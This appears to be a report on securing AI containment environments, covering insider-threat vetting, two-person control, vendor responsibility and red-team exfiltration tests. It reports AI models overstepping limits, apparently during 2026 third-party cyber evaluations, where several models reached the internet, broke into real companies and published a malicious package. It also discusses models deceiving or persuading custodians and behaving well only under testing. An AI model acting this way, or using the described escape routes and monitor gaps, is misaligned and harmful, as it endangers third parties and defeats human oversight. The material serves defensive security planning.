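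Alfozan is still charged only with intercepting conversations. Prosecutors said in November that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. One of them then told a hearing on 24 November that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" for now, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

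If they are, a better lock would have been the simplest prevention. The Los Angeles Times reports that only executives and their assistants could book the room, but a booking rule does not keep anyone from walking in. A camera inside would also have helped, but OpenAI added one only after the discovery.

The company's search for devices found the recorder within about two days, but the company may not have found the leak that quickly. The alleged recordings span the whole of September, and OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. If the filing is right, most of the recordings must have come from another device or an earlier visit.

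### Grading positions by the harm they allow

A company can't watch everyone closely, so it has to decide which jobs need the most scrutiny. The SL5 draft gives every position one of five Sensitivity Levels according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for weight custodians, the few people who control the weights directly. The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever the job's duties change.

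The levels determine how thoroughly the company checks a person and what that person must agree to. Each level adds to the obligations of the one below.

| Level | Background check | What the access agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
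| SenL-4 | Disclosure form and interviews with the person and their referees | Notice of travel and acceptance of two-person control |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", named after the form for US security clearance applicants. The private version relies on sources that a company may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues also want safeguards for people who start work before their checks are complete, since a new employee could otherwise do damage before the check rules them out.

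People change after a company hires them, so the draft requires repeat checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. A warning sign or a move to a more sensitive job also triggers a new check. About 18 and a half months passed between Ding's first upload and Google's discovery, so even the slowest schedule would have included one check in that time. That check might have revealed the company he had founded, but it might also have come after he had uploaded most of the files.

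Access agreements depend on people telling the truth. Someone in Ding's position could have signed the SenL-3 agreement and kept quiet about his second job. The agreement would still have been useful, because proof of the hidden job would have given his employer a reason to suspend his access before anyone could prove a theft.

The draft also assigns levels to outside developers' staff who work on critical components, so Birch's engineers would need one. Any visiting supplier without SenL-5 would need an escort at all times inside the secure rooms.

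### Monitoring and the joint team

Between checks, the company relies on monitoring. Under the SL5 draft, monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close observation of how custodians use restricted systems.

Different departments usually hold different parts of the evidence. In Ding's case, the network team could have seen the uploads, and the personnel department might have known about his travel. Building security held the badge records, which prosecutors say were false on some days because an intern had used Ding's card while Ding was in China. Taken alone, each record had a possible innocent explanation, but a badge used in California while its owner is in China is much harder to explain.

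The draft calls for a joint insider-threat team from information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. The team can suspend a person's access when warning signs justify it. The NIST text that the draft builds on reports compelling evidence that workplace conflict or lasting resentment often precedes some types of insider crime, so personnel records can help the team decide where to look. It also says that using these records raises serious privacy concerns and that lawyers should be involved.

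Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place formal insider-threat programmes at the third level of their scale for algorithmic insights, together with data classification and divided networks. They think a company can probably reach that level without changing beyond recognition. Because RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft use the same NIST catalogue, a company that starts with SL3 shouldn't have to rebuild its programme to reach a higher level.

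Most alarms will be false even if monitoring is good. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are dishonest, and its monitoring software flags 80% of dishonest employees and 1% of honest ones. It will flag four dishonest people and about 50 honest ones, so only about one flagged person in 14 has done anything wrong. Any search for something rare has this problem. An alarm should therefore lead to a discreet check or a temporary loss of access, not an accusation.

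### Two-person control and the arithmetic of collusion

Two-person control requires two people to approve an operation, so the company does not need to know who is dishonest. The SL5 draft applies it to sensitive operations on protected models and their encryption keys. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce two-person control with split secrets or with software that waits for both approvals. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule especially important because private vetting may not catch a capable attacker.

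The rule suits rare, clearly defined actions, such as moving a copy of the weights. It would not have stopped Ding, because opening technical documents was part of his daily work and no company can assign a second person to every document. NIST also warns that waiting for a second approval could endanger people in an emergency. Alder could let any operator shut a system down alone but require two to export anything from it.

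The rule's protection depends on how many people can take part. Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, though nobody knows the real figure. The chance that both members of a given pair are corrupt is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

That looks very safe, but 50 custodians form 1,225 possible pairs. If corrupt custodians can find each other and arrange to work together, the company has to worry about whether two of them exist at all. With *n* custodians, each corrupt with probability *p*, the chance is:

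P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The formula subtracts the chance that nobody is corrupt and the chance that exactly one person is. The table gives the results for three rates of corruption.

| Number of custodians | 1% corrupt | 0.5% corrupt | 0.2% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Cutting the number of custodians from 50 to ten reduces the risk that at least two are corrupt from about 9% to 0.4%. To get a similar result with 50 custodians, vetting would have to screen out about four of every five corrupt candidates. Requiring three people instead of two would also help, reducing the risk with 50 custodians to about 1.4%.

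Another rule in the SL5 draft makes it harder to keep the number small. Researchers who use the SL5 network have to work in its secure rooms, which only people with SenL-5 may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, the rule would require hundreds of researchers to have either SenL-5 or a constant escort who has it. If Alder gave SenL-5 to 200 people, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be about 60% on the same assumptions. Alder would do better to separate permission to enter a room from permission to approve operations on weights, and give the second to very few people.

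### How recruitment changes the odds

NIST suggests rotating the people who share approval duties, to make collusion harder. If each custodian's corruption were independent of the others', rotation would make collusion easier. Suppose 50 custodians work in 25 permanent pairs. The chance that at least one pair is entirely corrupt is about 0.25%. If partners change at random every shift, any two corrupt custodians will eventually work together, after 49 shifts on average. They could wait for that shift, so the risk would climb towards the 9% in the table.

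But corruption is rarely independent. A dishonest custodian with a permanent partner knows exactly whom to recruit and has months to do it. If one in ten such attempts succeeds, the chance that a given pair is corrupt rises from 0.01% to about 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of the 25 pairs is corrupt rises to about 5%. Rotation interrupts that relationship, but it also introduces the recruiter to more colleagues. Which arrangement is safer depends on how easily people can be recruited and how often those who refuse report the attempt, and nobody has good figures for either. Assigning partners at short notice seems sensible in any case, because it makes a theft harder to plan.

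An outside recruiter can corrupt both people. In 2019 US prosecutors alleged that one go-between persuaded two Twitter employees to obtain private data about critics of the Saudi government, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged With Helping Saudis Spy on Critics*. The alleged rewards included cash and a luxury watch. When two people have the same recruiter, multiplying their separate probabilities of being corrupted gives far too low a figure for the chance that both are. A shared grievance or a manager who pressures both of them has a similar effect.

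Having few custodians also makes each one easier to target. A foreign intelligence service that knows there are only ten can study each of them for years. Alder should therefore keep their names confidential where it can, and make it easy for them to report an approach without being penalized.

Two-person approval can also fail when the second person is honest but approves every request without reading it, because a dishonest colleague then needs no accomplice. Alder could test for this by occasionally submitting a harmless request that should be refused.

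### Know-how that leaves in conversation

Two-person control can't protect what people already know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name casual talk, conference presentations and social contact as major risks that technical controls can't address alone. A short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to reveal an insight, and the employee may not intend a breach.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that fewer people know the whole of any important method. An engineer might know how one part of a training process works but not how the parts fit together. If the engineer talks too freely, or someone records a meeting, the listener learns only part of the method.

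This hinders research. People often solve problems by talking to colleagues on other teams, and a team that never hears about a failed experiment may repeat it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more when protecting insights than when protecting weights at the top two levels, because the restrictions affect more of the working day. These restrictions include limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some researchers would probably leave rather than accept them, and take what they know with them.

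Alder could reasonably apply such rules to the few methods that would most help a competitor and accept weaker protection for the rest. Trying to keep everything secret would also make it harder for staff to tell which secrets matter.

### AI systems as insiders and accomplices

The SL5 draft counts a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) as an insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to such models. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states already address much of this threat, and they expect later versions to address it more directly.

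Until then, a company has to adapt the controls it uses for people. Some carry over easily. Alder can give a model only the access it needs, and it can record everything the model reads and writes, which no employee would tolerate. A model has no previous employers, so the nearest equivalent to a background check is to test it before it gets access and to test each new version before replacing it. A model might behave well only while someone is testing it, so it should not get unlimited access because of a good result.

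Two copies of one model should never count as two people when an operation needs two approvals. If the model has a 1% chance of being willing to help with a breach, its copies will very likely share the fault, so the chance that both fail is close to 1%, not the 0.01% it would be if they failed independently. A model from another developer is a better check, but only to the extent that its faults are different. Agents can also help one another, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. For operations on weights, both approvals should come from people, although a model could still raise objections.

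The people who approve transfers may depend on a model for their information. Suppose an agent falsely tells a custodian that a file contains routine test results, and the custodian approves its transfer. The custodian is a deceived insider, even though everyone followed the two-person rule. Separate software that the agent can't change should show both approvers what is actually about to be transferred. If an agent claims that a manager has agreed to something, the custodian should check with the manager.

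Persuasion may be harder to guard against than deception. An employee who became convinced that a model was being mistreated, or that it should be free to act outside the company, might help it deliberately and see this as an act of conscience. A model that talks to all 50 custodians can try the same argument on each of them, which makes it, like the outside recruiter, a single source that could corrupt several custodians. Alder could reduce the danger by recording custodians' work conversations with models and giving the two approvers different assistants. It isn't known how often any of this would happen with trained custodians.

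A person may also use a model as an unwitting accomplice. The complaint against Alfozan alleges that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building and hiding a recorder. It also alleges that he used a workplace tool to find out where the company's leaders met. OpenAI said its own models had helped it identify who planted the device.

An internal AI assistant should be able to open only what its user may open. Repeated questions unrelated to the user's job could be reported to the joint team as a weak warning sign. Most will be innocent, since new employees also ask about things outside their work.

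### What a private employer may ask and watch

A government can require applicants for secret work to accept intrusive checks, but a company has less power to do so. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they want is feasible in California and Illinois, where privacy, background-check and biometric laws may restrict it. Illinois's biometric law could apply even to a fingerprint lock on the front door. Alder would need to settle these questions state by state before promising any particular level of monitoring in a contract.

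Restrictions on former employees have a similar problem. The draft calls for them at SenL-5, but California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A company there can still hold former employees to a duty of confidentiality, but it can't easily stop them from taking the jobs where they would be most tempted to breach it.

Although Ding and Alfozan both came from abroad, two cases, one of them undecided, are a poor reason to screen by nationality. Alfozan's lawyer has urged people not to make assumptions based on his being Saudi. US law also generally prohibits employment discrimination based on national origin. The NIST text on screening outside developers still lists citizenship and nationality among possible criteria, so a company that copied it without legal advice could get into legal trouble.

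A company may be unable to verify records from some countries, and a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens. Asking everyone at a given level the same questions about foreign contacts, debts and outside pressure would be fairer than judging them by nationality. It would also catch risks that a passport doesn't reveal, such as a citizen whom a foreign service has bribed.

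### Protecting whistleblowers

Someone who gathers evidence that a company is hiding a danger can look like a thief, because they may open files outside their normal work, keep copies and contact people outside the company. A monitoring system designed to catch someone like Ding would probably flag them too, and a company with something to hide could use its insider-threat team to find them. Employees who fear this might stay silent even if the company never does it.

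Alder's access agreements should therefore state that they don't prevent reports to the authorities. The insider-threat team should have no access to the anonymous reporting channel that California's SB 53 requires, and it should need outside approval before investigating anyone known to have raised a concern. Thieves may abuse these protections by claiming afterwards that they were collecting evidence. Alder can reduce this risk by offering a secure way to give documents to a regulator, so that an honest employee has no need to store them in a private account.

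### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but doubt that this version is strong enough against the most capable states. A company can check criminal records and speak to referees, but it usually can't find out whether an intelligence service has already noticed a candidate's contacts. In their draft, they suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal powers.

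Government help would have disadvantages. Clearances take time, and many of the best researchers might not qualify for one. Officials would gain influence over whom a private company employs, which may worry staff who want to be free to criticise the government. A clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty either, since some people who held one have become spies.

For the kind of insider SL3 is meant to stop, private measures look adequate if a company applies them. Google could have noticed Ding's uploads on its own network, and nothing in the evidence against him suggests that it needed a secret file to catch him. Against a state, a company without government help should assume that at least one custodian will pass every check and still be disloyal. It should decide how many custodians to have, and what any two of them can do together, on that assumption. The record of those decisions may matter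 if a court has to decide whether the employer is liable for a rogue employee's actions.

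## Dividing responsibility between builder and operator

A company can vet and watch its own staff, but other firms often build or run its containment environment. In the earlier example, Alder trains the model, Birch builds the cluster and Cedar runs the tests. All three may work carefully and still leave a route out of the environment open, because each thinks one of the others has closed it. Something like this happened in 2026 at Irregular, an evaluation vendor, where models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet during security tests and broke into real companies.

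### What the buyer writes into the contract

RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft both draw on NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Under control SA-4, an organisation that buys a system states in the contract, among other things, the security functions it needs, how strong they must be, who is responsible for what, and the criteria for accepting the finished system.

A requirement such as "The range shall be isolated" is inadequate because it doesn't specify how strong the isolation must be. Alder could instead require that no machine in Cedar's range can connect to any outside address except the one that serves the model, even if the agent has taken full control of that machine. The matching acceptance criterion would be that a named person tries to connect to other outside addresses from every machine and fails each time.

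Two more controls require the builder to supply evidence. NIST calls whoever makes a system its "developer", which here means Birch, not Alder. SA-17 requires Birch to produce a security design showing which component performs each function and how the components work together. SA-11 requires Birch to plan security tests, run them, hand over the results and correct the flaws it finds. A dishonest builder could fake the results, or test everything except a connection it had hidden. NIST therefore offers an optional addition in which an independent party checks the plan and the evidence.

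If Cedar hires Birch, Alder has no contract with Birch. SR-3(3) addresses this by requiring the main contractor's security terms to appear in its subcontracts too, and Thiergart and colleagues include the same rule among the SL5 draft's main supply-chain measures. Birch then has a contractual duty, but nobody has to compare the finished network with Alder's original request, and "no internet access" may have become "standard network settings" after two rounds of negotiation.

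An acceptance test also goes out of date. A range that was sealed on delivery may have an open connection a month later because another customer's test needed one. SA-9, NIST's control for outside services, suits an evaluation vendor better in this respect because it requires the buyer to monitor the provider's compliance throughout the service.

### Roles in the ETSI standard and in cloud computing

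EN 304 223, a European standard from the telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems and assigns them by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control access to the system's data and protect its integrity. One company can hold several roles. Developers test a system before releasing it, and operators, with the developers' support, test it again before deploying it.

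In a test at Irregular, Anthropic would be the developer. Irregular connects the model to its own practice network, so it looks like the system operator and would have to test the setup first. The standard fits this case awkwardly, though, because it seems aimed mainly at systems that organisations use regularly, not at a test that lasts a few days. Birch builds rooms and networks but never creates or deploys an AI system, so none of the roles clearly covers it.

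Cloud companies divide security work with their customers by layer. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another, while the customer secures its own accounts, data and settings. Amazon Web Services calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare virtual machines has to set its own network rules, while one that buys a finished application has much less to configure.

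Dividing responsibility works fairly well when each setting belongs to one side. A customer that leaves its own database open to the internet can hardly blame the provider. In an outside test of a model, however, some important facts depend on both sides. For example, the developer may write "you have no internet access", but whether that is true depends on the vendor's network.

### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

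When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude entered a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each with a different victim, and all involved Irregular's environments.

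Every test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. The models also ran without the filters that block misuse of Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability.

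In the first incident, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised at some point in each run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

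In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions inside the exercise telling a fictional company's employees to install software that did not exist. It wrote a malicious program and published it under that software's name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The program stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.

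In the third case, an internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others, and then broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified the three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

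In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. That brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found them only while gathering records for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. Anthropic then extended the search well beyond its cyber tests, to about 481 million transcripts, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

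Having to show the records to an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own urgent search. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's findings on the incidents do not appear to be public yet. It published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that report concerned the use of AI to speed up research and was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

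### How much of the fault lies with the model

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the setup was more at fault than the model's aims. If that were right, most of the blame would fall on whoever configured the network and whoever should have checked it.

By September the company had partly changed its mind. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points midway through its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real changed its actions little, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

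This shifts some responsibility back to the developer, because Irregular did not train the models, but it doesn't excuse the open connection. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and containment environments exist partly because nobody can be sure how an untested model will behave.

### The same failure at Meta and Google

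Meta disclosed its case on 5 August 2026. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access, and said the model had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service, according to The News. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems.

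Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask which standards governed the isolation of the test environment, who could approve running a model with reduced safeguards, whether Meta staff had watched the test live, and when Meta had told the victim. A good contract would have settled most of these questions before the test began.

Google's case was older but became public later. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test at Irregular. It got into one, which shared its name with the fictional target, by guessing a password. It got into the other two after web searches for the name led it to public repositories containing other companies' credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street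 Journal had reported them.

Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That defence is weak with respect to containment, because the model stopped only after it had entered systems without authorization. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, about two months after these break-ins.

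### Irregular's own findings

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the scenario with the shared company name. The test that went wrong was about insider risk and measured whether a model could help a dishonest employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers chose the name. They usually check that such names are not in use, but they missed a little-known web address. Their instructions gave the model the target's addresses inside the practice network, and the model stayed there in the vast majority of runs.

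Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the incidents. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and results are typically due within 48 to 72 hours. Ordinary monitoring software is little help because it flags most of what a model does in a hacking test, where the model is told to attack systems.

The two companies' accounts don't fully match. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. A shared name can't explain the malicious program on PyPI, though one network setting might have exposed all the scenarios. Irregular says the model knew where its target was, and Anthropic says the prompt didn't limit where it could look. Both can be true, because a model can know its target's location without being forbidden to look elsewhere.

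Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This seems reasonable, but it means a vendor and its customers can't treat "no internet" as an unspoken default. Someone has to write down whether each test should have internet access.

Irregular had relevant expertise. Its chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. The SL5 draft's acknowledgements list Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo (not the Nevo who worked on the RAND report), and one of his colleagues, although neither is an author of the draft.

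A customer therefore can't treat a vendor's reputation as proof that its network is sealed. A firm that helps write a standard also shouldn't be the only one to certify that it meets it, and that includes developers whose security staff contributed to the SL5 draft. The connection isn't evidence of bad faith, and it doesn't show that those standards are wrong. RAND's scale deals with the theft of weights, and nobody has reported that any weights left Irregular.

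### A boundary that each side left to the other

Nobody has suggested that an insider planned any of this, and the models didn't have to get past a barrier. Anthropic lists several precautions either company could have taken, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs live and reading more of the transcripts. Both companies could have found the open connection, but apparently neither was specifically responsible for looking for it.

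Reading transcripts was unlikely to be enough. The six runs were among 141,006, so a reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of reading any of the six. Trying to connect to an outside address from the same machines could have revealed the problem before the first run. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the boundary, separately from whoever looks for misbehaviour inside it.

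Organisational boundaries seem to have mattered too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security drive that began in early April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company admits that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The environments that Anthropic's own teams didn't run received the least attention, although models were working in them without their usual safeguards.

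Someone acting in bad faith can also exploit an honest mistake of this kind. The connection was open in some tests from January at the latest, while the companies on both sides believed it was closed. An insider who knew about it could have moved material out with little risk of meeting a control designed to stop them. If someone had opened it on purpose, the evidence might have looked much like that of a careless setting. Investigators should find out who made the change and why before accepting "misconfiguration" as the explanation.

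### Who should do what in an outside test

The table shows one possible way to divide work between a developer and an evaluation vendor that builds and runs the range. The last two columns apply this division to the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

| Task | Who should do it | What happened | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the isolation | Developer, in writing, for each test | The two companies misunderstood each other about internet access | Yes |
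| Configure it | Vendor | A misconfiguration left the connection open | Yes |
| Prove it before the test | A named final checker, using evidence from the vendor | Neither company checked every route | Yes |
| Choose fictional targets | Vendor, with a fresh check before each run | One name matched a real web address | Yes, in one incident |
| Tell the model its limits | Developer, after the vendor confirms the facts | The prompt denied internet access and named no forbidden systems | Yes |
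| Watch the logs | Vendor during the run, developer independently | Nobody noticed the intrusions for up to three months | Yes |
| Stop the run | Either company, without the other's consent | No person stopped a run, because nobody knew | Yes, for lack of monitoring |
| Tell the victims | Developer, with the vendor's records | Anthropic made contact three days after identifying the incidents, but could not reach one victim at first | Partly, because detection came so late |
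| Prevent misuse by the vendor's staff | Vendor vets and supervises them, and the developer limits and audits their access | Neither company has reported any misuse | Not put to the test |

The first three rows depend on one another. If the specification is ambiguous, the vendor can configure the range exactly as it understood the request, and the range will pass a check against the vendor's own design. The final checker therefore has to compare the working network with what the developer asked for.

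*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, welcomed Anthropic's review of its records but found it concerning that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Irregular is right that real-time monitoring is difficult when every run contains attacks, but it is much simpler to check the network log for whether any machine has contacted an address outside the range. In a sealed range, one such contact is enough reason to stop the run, whatever the model was trying to do.

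The duty to tell victims needs a deadline and a party responsible for meeting it, because the vendor may wait to protect its customers' confidentiality and the developer may want to finish its investigation first. Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' public comments. That is courteous to customers, but a company whose passwords an agent has stolen needs to change them at once. Alder and Cedar could agree beforehand that either may warn a victim as soon as it has good reason to suspect an intrusion, without naming the other.

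### Misuse by the vendor's staff

The risk in the last row of the table is easy to forget because nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests it. A vendor's engineers can often use a model before its release, with its safeguards reduced. They see transcripts that may describe new ways of attacking software, and after an accident they may also hold credentials that the model took from a real company. A dishonest engineer could use the model to attack a target of their choosing and disguise the attack as a test.

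Vetting by the vendor helps, but Alder can't rely on it alone, since Alder's contract is with Cedar, not its employees. The weights stay on Alder's servers, so every request from Cedar passes through those servers, and Alder can compare the requests with the tests it ordered. Alder would have reason to suspend access if it found unexplained use at night or work on a target outside the agreed scenarios.

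Cedar's records could also show that somebody at Alder had asked for an unusual test or an unnecessary connection. Each company then has a record that the other's insiders can't easily alter, which is one advantage of involving two firms.

### Anthropic's new conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and has resumed the evaluations on that basis.

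By default, a test environment has no internet access and connects only to the model. The vendor confirms that each challenge is solvable, since a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere, as happened in several of the incidents. A monitor given the scope of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes outside it.

The new rule on prompts requires every prompt to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to express limits as instructions. If the vendor has left a connection open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" still applies, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as imitations. The developer's part of the work therefore no longer depends on the vendor having done its part correctly.

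The practices call for verifying that the range is sealed before every evaluation, but they don't specify who signs for the verification or whether Anthropic must see the result. Vendors could read this as their own task and do it well. But if Anthropic assumed so without asking for evidence, it would repeat the assumption that failed before.

Irregular's planned changes would fill part of the gap. The firm intends to work with its customers to document each test's setup and assumptions, recheck fictional names before each run, and expand its manual review. It has also promised a paper on good practice and is creating an internal team to question the firm's beliefs about containment. Such a team is useful, but it still reports to the company whose work it questions.

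### Three ways to divide the duty

The simplest arrangement holds the developer responsible for everything. The developer knows the most about the model, decides to remove the safeguards, and usually has more money than its vendor. Outsiders also know whom to contact. Anthropic came close to this position when it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But a developer can't directly control a network that another firm runs, and taking over that control makes the test less independent. It would also be wasteful for every customer of one vendor to inspect the same network from scratch, and a vendor with no responsibility has less reason to be careful.

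Under a second arrangement, each party is responsible for what it controls, much as in cloud computing. Cedar would be responsible for the network and Alder for the prompt. This gives each duty to the firm best able to perform it, and works well for routine tasks such as updating software. It works badly when a failure comes from how the parts interact. Suppose Cedar leaves internet access on because it thinks the test needs it, while Alder writes the prompt believing that access is off. Each firm can blame the other, and neither had a duty to check that the prompt matched the network settings.

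A joint duty closes that gap in principle, but it can make both parties careless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each company misses an open connection 10% of the time when it checks carefully, and their mistakes are independent. Both then miss it 1% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and misses it 40% of the time, both miss it 16% of the time, which is worse than one careful company working alone.

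Naming a final checker deals with this better than the other arrangements do. Both companies keep their own duties, and one named person must confirm before each test that the working environment matches the written specification. That person needs the authority to refuse and enough time to check, which a 48-hour turnaround may not allow. They also shouldn't belong to the team waiting for the results.

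For a test like those at Irregular, the checker should probably come from the developer, because Alder can withhold access to the model until it has seen the evidence. Cedar should sign too, since two-person control across two companies makes collusion harder. If the environment holds the weights or has to withstand attack by a state, an independent specialist would be a better choice, because the attacker may have recruited some of Alder's staff. One specialist could also serve all of a vendor's customers if the vendor lets the specialist share the findings.

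Like the second person in two-person control, a named checker may start to approve everything unread. Cedar can test for this by deliberately leaving a harmless fault in a range that isn't in use. The checker also needs protection from blame for delays, or approving will always be the easiest decision.

Doing everything in one company doesn't remove the need for such a person. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that its models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside. If Alder is developer, builder and operator, its infrastructure team and its researchers can misunderstand each other just as two companies can, and they may have no contract to consult.

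## Testing the environment and watching it in use

Whoever signs off on an environment needs evidence that it is sealed, and its operator needs to find out quickly when it no longer is. That evidence can go out of date fast. In July 2026 OpenAI closed the holes it knew of in a test environment and restarted its tests, and by the start of the next day its agents had reached the internet again.

### Checking every way out

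Birch should first list everything that connects the environment to anything else, including network cables, remote-support connections, error reports, shared software services, portable drives and the people who carry them. Before any model runs, a tester should try each electronic path from inside the environment by sending a harmless message to a server that Alder owns. If the message arrives, the path is open. The tester should assume that the agent fully controls its own machine, because a block that the agent can switch off doesn't protect anything.

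The check also has to cover whatever can be reached through the services the agents are allowed to use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the agents had no direct internet access but got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. A tester who only tried to connect to the internet from the agents' own machines would have found no way out.

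Birch therefore has to trace what each service available to the agent can reach, and continue until it gets to the outer wall. The tester should assume the agent controls each service. It is often simpler to remove the service, as OpenAI eventually did.

### Trying to get something out

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and run exfiltration tests at a frequency it sets. Unlike a path check, these tests also show whether anyone notices the loss.

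The tester tries to send out a dummy file of random data as large as the weights, to check the bandwidth cap, and a made-up encryption key, to check whether a short secret can get out. Alder needs both tests because a cap that delays a terabyte for months lets a 256-bit key out almost immediately. For each test, the tester should record how much data got out, how long it took, when somebody noticed, and whether that person had the authority to stop it. At least one test should be slow enough to resemble ordinary traffic, because a careful thief would avoid a sudden spike.

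A company could technically meet SC-7(10) by testing once every five years. Alder's contract should set the interval, for example, every three months and after any change to the boundary.

### An outside team with a valid badge

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Many red teams start outside and try to break in, which is a poor test of defences against insiders. For a containment environment, the team should also play an authorised employee. It should have an ordinary badge and login and a few weeks to prepare, then try to get a dummy file out unnoticed.

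Alder can then make the exercise harder, for example by giving the team a cooperative custodian, played by a volunteer, to see what two dishonest people can do together. It shouldn't have the team bribe or threaten real staff to find out who gives in, because this would harm people and destroy trust.

The team needs written permission, a contact who can halt the exercise, and a rule against touching real weights. Only a few people should know the dates, because guards who expect a test will be unusually alert. The team members also become new insiders, and their report describes the environment's weaknesses, so Alder has to protect it as carefully as the construction drawings.

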